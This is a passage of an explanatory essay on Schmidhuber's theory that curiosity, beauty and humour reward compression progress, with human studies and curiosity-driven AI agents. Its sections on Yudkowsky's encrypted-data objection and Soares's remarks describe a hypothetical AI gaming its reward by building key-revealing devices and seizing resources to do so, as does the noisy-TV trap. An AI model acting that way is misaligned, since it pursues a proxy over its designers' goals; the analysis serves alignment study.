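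This is better than a theory of humour based on surprise alone, but it ignores the rudeness of the missing word, which matters to this joke. The "three Rs" (reading, writing and arithmetic) also don't all have the initial letter we're led to expect, and also make sense after a moment's thought, but few people laugh at them even the first time. Solving a small puzzle may be necessary for a joke like this one, but not enough to make it funny. Schmidhuber treats laughter as one case of a broader pleasure in learning. When he taught himself to juggle three balls in front of a mirror, he noticed an idiotic grin on his face every time he improved.

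In science the saving is easier to put into numbers. A notebook might hold 1,000 measurements of how far an apple has fallen after a given time, each taking 20 bits. Someone who knows that the distance grows with the square of the time needs to record only the formula and the measurement errors. If the formula takes 200 bits and each error takes five, the total falls from 20,000 bits to 5,200. Newton's law of gravity covers apples, the Moon and the planets with one formula, so the bits needed to state it are spread over many observations. Schmidhuber reserves the word "discovery" for unusually large savings of this kind, and he thinks physicists design experiments to produce data that will allow the next one.

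Schmidhuber counts Einstein's general relativity as further progress, since it explains deviations from Newton's predictions. But the best-known deviation in 1915 was an extra turn in Mercury's orbit of about 43 arcseconds per century, so general relativity must have shortened the description of the observations then on record by a tiny amount compared with Newton's theory. Physicists nevertheless rank the two discoveries together. Data that general relativity compressed later, such as the bending of starlight, could reasonably count toward its importance, but the reward in Schmidhuber's formula depends only on the history so far. The formula therefore can't account for the excitement in 1915 unless physicists were also anticipating future compression.

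Schmidhuber thinks the main difference between science and art is that a scientist writes the new regularity down. Someone looking at a painting may feel that things now make sense without being able to tell which of her memories have become easier to encode.

### Other pleasures and the ideal ratio

The theory does not cover everything people call beautiful. Schmidhuber excludes the pleasure of a hot bath on a cold day and of a song that recalls a first kiss, because these pleasures come from bodily needs or emotional associations. He also separates an artist's joy in making something new from her pleasure in praise and money.

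The exclusions are sensible, but they make the theory harder to test on real tastes. Many people love songs they have known for decades and can have little left to learn from. Schmidhuber can attribute this to memories, or suppose that the listener still notices something new each time. Either may be true of a particular song, but using it as an explanation would require measuring the memories or the learning separately from the enjoyment.

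Schmidhuber's theory, like the Wundt curve, predicts that people lose interest at both extremes of complexity, but for a different reason. A fixed ratio of order to complexity, such as Bense's 1/e, scores an object by its present state. Suppose two listeners each need 900 bits to encode the same tune and divide it into expected and unexpected parts in the same way. Any such ratio gives the tune the same score for both. If one listener is about to compress the tune to 600 bits and the other will never improve on 900, Schmidhuber's theory predicts that the first will be absorbed and the second will find the tune as dull as noise.

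## 2009 to 2026: tests in people and machines, and the encrypted-data objection

In 2009 Schmidhuber suggested how psychologists could test a prediction like this. People would try to anticipate a sequence of events that follows a rule they don't yet know, and rate how rewarding the task feels as they improve. The psychologists would check whether the reward is strongest when people's predictions improve fastest, and whether it vanishes when the predictions become perfect or stop improving. He also wanted brain scans to see where the reward arises.

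Suppose someone predicts 50%, 55%, 80%, 90% and 90% of the events correctly in five rounds. If people enjoy progress, her ratings should peak in the third round and fall to a low in the fifth. If they enjoy being right, the ratings should rise until the fourth round and then stay high.

### What people look at and choose to learn

Schmidhuber counted Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi's eye-movement study, *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention* (2005), as early support. They recorded where people looked while watching videos, and used relative entropy to measure the surprise at each spot by how far a new frame shifted a computer model's beliefs, much as in the curious agents of 1995. Of all the shifts in gaze, 72% went to places more surprising than average, and the figure rose to 84% for places that all the viewers chose at once. But the study measured attention, not enjoyment, and people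 also look at a sudden movement because it might be dangerous.

Alexandr Ten and colleagues (2021), in *Humans Monitor Learning Progress in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, came closer to Schmidhuber's questions. They let nearly 400 people choose freely among four guessing tasks, which ranged from a very easy one to one that was impossible because its answers were random. People would stay with the easiest task if they liked only being right, or with the random one if they liked only surprise. The models that best fitted people's choices included both recent learning progress and the share of correct answers, which people used to avoid tasks that were too easy. So progress seems to be one influence on what people choose to learn. These choices don't establish that people also enjoy progress, since people can pick a task because they think they ought to master it.

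*A Computational Model of Aesthetic Value* (Aenne Brielmann and Peter Dayan, 2022) adds together two sources of pleasure. One is how easily the observer processes the object now, measured by how probable it is under the observer's model of the world. The other is how much the object improves the processing of things the observer expects to meet later. The first resembles Schmidhuber's beauty, because probable things have short codes, and the second resembles his interestingness. Unlike in Schmidhuber's theory, a beautiful object still gives pleasure once it is familiar, which would explain why people keep playing songs they have known for decades. In simulations, the model reproduced known effects of exposure, complexity and symmetry on people's ratings. This is weaker evidence than a successful new prediction, because a model with two terms and adjustable weights can fit more patterns than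 a model with one term.

The pace of learning may matter as well. Schmidhuber says that someone looking at a painting should move her eyes in whatever order yields the most new and quickly learnable regularity. Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, doubts that people can do this, because they discount later rewards hyperbolically, so that a reward r that is t days away feels worth about r/(1 + t). Offered 10 units today or 15 tomorrow, such a person takes the 10, because tomorrow's 15 feels worth only 15/2, or 7.5. Ten days earlier she would have preferred the 15, because 15/12 is more than 10/11. By the same reasoning, she plans to look at a painting slowly but rushes once she is in front of it. Looks suggests that people therefore prefer works that control the pace for them, even if they learn less in total. He reports no experiment, but one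 could test this by showing the same story to some people at a fixed pace and letting others skip ahead.

### A device that reveals its own secrets

On 3 October 2009 Schmidhuber presented his theory at the Singularity Summit, a conference in New York. In the discussion afterwards, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objected that a machine built to maximise compression gains would not do art or science. Yudkowsky recounts in *AI Alignment*, a talk MIRI published, that he told Schmidhuber the machine would do better to build something that encrypts a stream of ones and zeros and then reveals the key.

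Suppose the device encrypts a million zeros with a random 256-bit key. To anyone without the key, the result looks like coin tosses, so the agent's compressor needs about a million bits to store it. Then the device shows the key. The old compressor needs 1,000,256 bits for the data and the key, while the new one needs 256 bits for the key, perhaps a few thousand for a decryption program, and a handful to describe the million zeros. With the next key, the agent already has the program, so it saves nearly a million bits.

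Most sources stop yielding compression progress once the agent has learned the rule. Here the agent can fully understand how the device works and still be unable to compress the next batch before seeing its key, because the key is random. The key must come after the data, because an agent that already had the key could encode the data in very few bits on arrival and would have almost nothing left to compress.

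It would be hard to get more reward from any other activity. As long as the compressor never does worse than storing the raw data, an agent can't save more bits than it observes, apart from any savings on the compressor it started with. Schmidhuber assumed that human senses take in 100,000 bits per second, which makes the limit 360 million bits an hour. The device comes within a fraction of one percent of that. A scientist saves far fewer bits, because most of what she sees in an hour is either already predictable or remains noise.

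Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, adds that a powerful agent would appropriate resources to build such devices. He directs the objection at the goal Schmidhuber states in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, which is to produce observations with previously unknown but "quickly learnable algorithmic regularity". The encrypted stream fits that description because an agent can learn its regularity very quickly by reading the key.

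According to Yudkowsky's *Unforeseen maximum*, Schmidhuber called compression gain the best and most moral utility function for an AI. Schmidhuber's paper from the same year makes a more modest proposal, in which the real goal of many systems is to solve problems set from outside and curiosity helps them do so. His *Formal Theory of Fun and Creativity Explains Science, Art, Music, Humor* likewise combines external and intrinsic reward, for example by adding them.

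Adding external rewards does not answer the objection. If the device yields 360 million bits of intrinsic reward an hour, the external reward must exceed that to draw the agent away. The designer could give curiosity a tiny weight, but then it would hardly encourage real discoveries either. A cap on intrinsic reward would limit the damage, but below the cap the agent would still have no reason to prefer physics to encrypted zeros.

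### What learning the seed is worth

Looks describes a similar case, which he credits to Steve Rayhawk. A pseudorandom generator expands a secret seed of n bits into 2ⁿ bits that look random. An agent without the seed needs about 2ⁿ bits to store them. Once it finds the seed, it needs only n bits plus a short generator program, so it saves nearly 2ⁿ bits. Most people would find this discovery very dull, even though it saves about a billion bits with a 30-bit seed.

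Looks points out that the gain disappears if running time is ignored. A program can store roughly the first n bits of the sequence, try every seed until one reproduces them, and then generate the rest. That program is about as short as one that contains the seed, so learning the seed doesn't improve compression.

He then considers Schmidhuber's time-sensitive measure, which adds one bit for each doubling of the running time, and concludes that the gain is at most logarithmic in n. A program that searches for the seed tries 2ⁿ seeds at about n steps each, which adds n + log₂ n bits. It must also store about n bits from the start of the sequence to check each seed against. A program that already has the seed stores those n bits instead, but it still needs about 2ⁿ steps to print the sequence, which adds another n. The totals are 2n + log₂ n and 2n, so learning the seed saves only log₂ n bits,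 or about five for a 30-bit seed.

The gain is this small only because the sequence is so long that printing it takes almost as much time as finding the seed. Yudkowsky's device can use a long key and a much shorter sequence. For a 256-bit seed and a million-bit sequence, the figures are roughly as follows, excluding the generator's fixed length.

| Compressor | Before the seed | After the seed | Saved |
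|---|---|---|---|
| Can try all seeds, time is free | 256 | 256 | 0 |
| Can try all seeds, time has a logarithmic cost | 520 | 276 | 244 |
| Can't try all seeds, time is free | 1,000,000 | 256 | 999,744 |

No physical computer can try 2²⁵⁶ seeds, so the last row applies to any real agent. As Looks says, the theory is meant for agents with limited computing power, which are the agents the objection affects.

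He proposes weighting compression progress by the importance of the data, so that books and human faces would count but the output of a pseudorandom generator would get no weight. Looks thinks that human curiosity already works this way and that even music and mathematics are worth compressing only because they grow out of bodily experience. Adding weights gives up much of what made the theory attractive. If they decide which regularities people care about, compression progress is only part of the explanation for curiosity, and someone has to specify the rest.

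The weights would also be hard to set correctly. An agent rewarded for compressing books could encrypt a library it had already read and reveal the keys one at a time. Soares argues against this kind of patching in general, because a system that still maximises the same quantity will look for the closest alternative that the patch still allows.

Another possibility is to change what counts as learning. After the first few keys, the agent learns only random numbers, from which it can infer nothing about anything else. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines epiplexity, a measure of the structure a computationally limited observer can learn from data. It excludes whatever looks random to such an observer, including the output of pseudorandom generators. An agent rewarded for epiplexity would probably soon stop using the device. However, the paper proposes epiplexity as a guide to choosing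 and generating training data. If it were used as a reward, a strong optimiser might find some other strange way to maximise it.

### The objection and human curiosity

People can decrypt a file of zeros on a laptop, but nobody enjoys it as much as a good joke. A defender of Schmidhuber's account of people could reply that a person never stores the million random-looking bits. She remembers "a screen of gibberish", which takes very little memory, so the key saves her almost no memory. This is a good reply, but it conflicts with Schmidhuber's advice to store the entire history. It would also require a theory of what people keep and what they throw away, and that choice would play much the same role as Looks's weights.

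Yudkowsky uses the case to illustrate a more general problem, which he calls unforeseen maxima. A programmer considers several things a machine might do, sees that the one scoring highest on the proposed goal is desirable, and concludes that the machine will do it. But the machine searches a larger set of options, and the highest-scoring one may be something the programmer never imagined and doesn't want. Yudkowsky agrees that science improves compression, so his argument is compatible with valuing compression as one good among others.

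Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative* suggests several reasons why people overlook such options. One is that they show an activity would serve a goal without asking whether something else would serve it better. This fits Schmidhuber's argument well. He gives plausible reasons to think that art and science produce compression progress, but to show that an agent maximising compression progress would pursue them, he would also have to compare them with everything else the agent could do.

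### Curiosity in working agents

The agents that researchers have built had trouble with something much simpler than encrypted data, a television showing unpredictable pictures. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Yuri Burda and colleagues trained agents in 54 environments, many of them video games, with prediction error as the only reward. Many of the agents did well without ever seeing the score. But when the researchers put such a television in a maze and let the agent change the channel, exploration slowed sharply. Schmidhuber had identified this weakness of prediction-error rewards in 1991.

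Rewarding learning progress avoids that trap, but the agent then needs to estimate how fast it is improving at each task. With thousands of tasks, repeatedly testing the agent on all of them takes too much computation. *MAGELLAN* (2025), by Loris Gaven and colleagues, trains a language-model agent to predict its own competence and progress. It uses similarities in meaning between goals, so practice on one goal also updates the estimates for related ones. In the researchers' test environment, it was the only method that let the agent master a large and changing set of goals.

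An agent can also make steady progress on endless trivial variations of one task. OMNI, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023, therefore uses a language model to judge which tasks people would find interesting. This is close to Looks's proposal, with the language model supplying the weights. A model trained on human writing would presumably rate encrypted zeros as uninteresting. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, accept that the approach works in practice but doubt how far it can be extended. A machine would not necessarily learn from the same things as a person, and current language models have no special ability to predict what they themselves are about to learn.

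Herrmann and Schmidhuber return to compression but redefine interestingness, which in the earlier theory was the compression progress the observer had just made. *Position* (Schmidhuber and Herrmann, 2026), which presents the same work at the machine-learning conference ICML, defines it as the compression progress to expect "under further engagement". An agent that generates its own training data needs such a forecast because it can measure its progress only after it has done the training. The new definition also better explains why physicists could find general relativity exciting in 1915 for the discoveries they expected from it.

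Learning to make the forecast is difficult. An object stops being interesting as the agent learns, so the correct forecast keeps changing. Measuring progress even once may require a whole round of training, and it is hard to tell which of the round's many examples produced the improvement. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore ask how much an agent can infer from the history of its progress alone.

They consider the shortest program that prints the data within a given running time. As the time limit rises, the length of that program stays the same or drops, and each drop is a breakthrough. They prove that the chance of another drop depends mainly on the gap since the last one, measured in bits of model complexity. Each further bit roughly halves the chance.

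Expected progress depends on how the data are generated. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare a monkey that types the data at random with one that types a random program whose output is the data. Suppose the best description so far takes 1,000 bits and the agent has examined models of up to 200 bits. If another breakthrough comes, it should save about 2 bits in the first case and 400 in the second. The breakthrough is also about 800 times as likely in the second case, so expected progress is about 160,000 times greater. Under a third assumption, the Speed Prior, which favours data that programs can produce quickly, expected progress is close to zero. Past progress is therefore a useful guide to future progress only under some assumptions about how the data are generated.

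The proofs involve running times that no physical computer could reach. To check the idea on a realistic scale, Herrmann and Schmidhuber ran every program up to a certain length in three very simple computing systems. They ran about 120 million programs in the first, 34 million in the second and 2.3 billion in the third, each for at most 100,000 steps. Recent progress again predicted further progress, and the prediction weakened as the gap grew. The Speed Prior gave less pessimistic predictions here than in the theory.

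This suggests that an agent should return to whatever gave it a breakthrough most recently. Systems such as MAGELLAN mainly use the size of recent progress, which matters little in Herrmann and Schmidhuber's analysis. But Herrmann and Schmidhuber experimented on the outputs of tiny programs and did not test the rule in an agent that chooses its own tasks. They expect a long record of progress to be a better guide in subjects such as biology and climate, where each discovery tends to uncover new puzzles.

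Encrypted data expose a gap between Herrmann and Schmidhuber's theory and a real learner. The theory includes the time a program takes to run but not the time needed to find it. A short program containing the key prints the encrypted stream quickly, so in theory the breakthrough comes at once and no more follow. Herrmann and Schmidhuber assume that a good learning system will stay close to this ideal, but no practical learner can do so without the key. It makes no progress until the device reveals the key, and then makes a huge breakthrough. If it follows the rule of returning to the source of its latest breakthrough, it goes back to the device.
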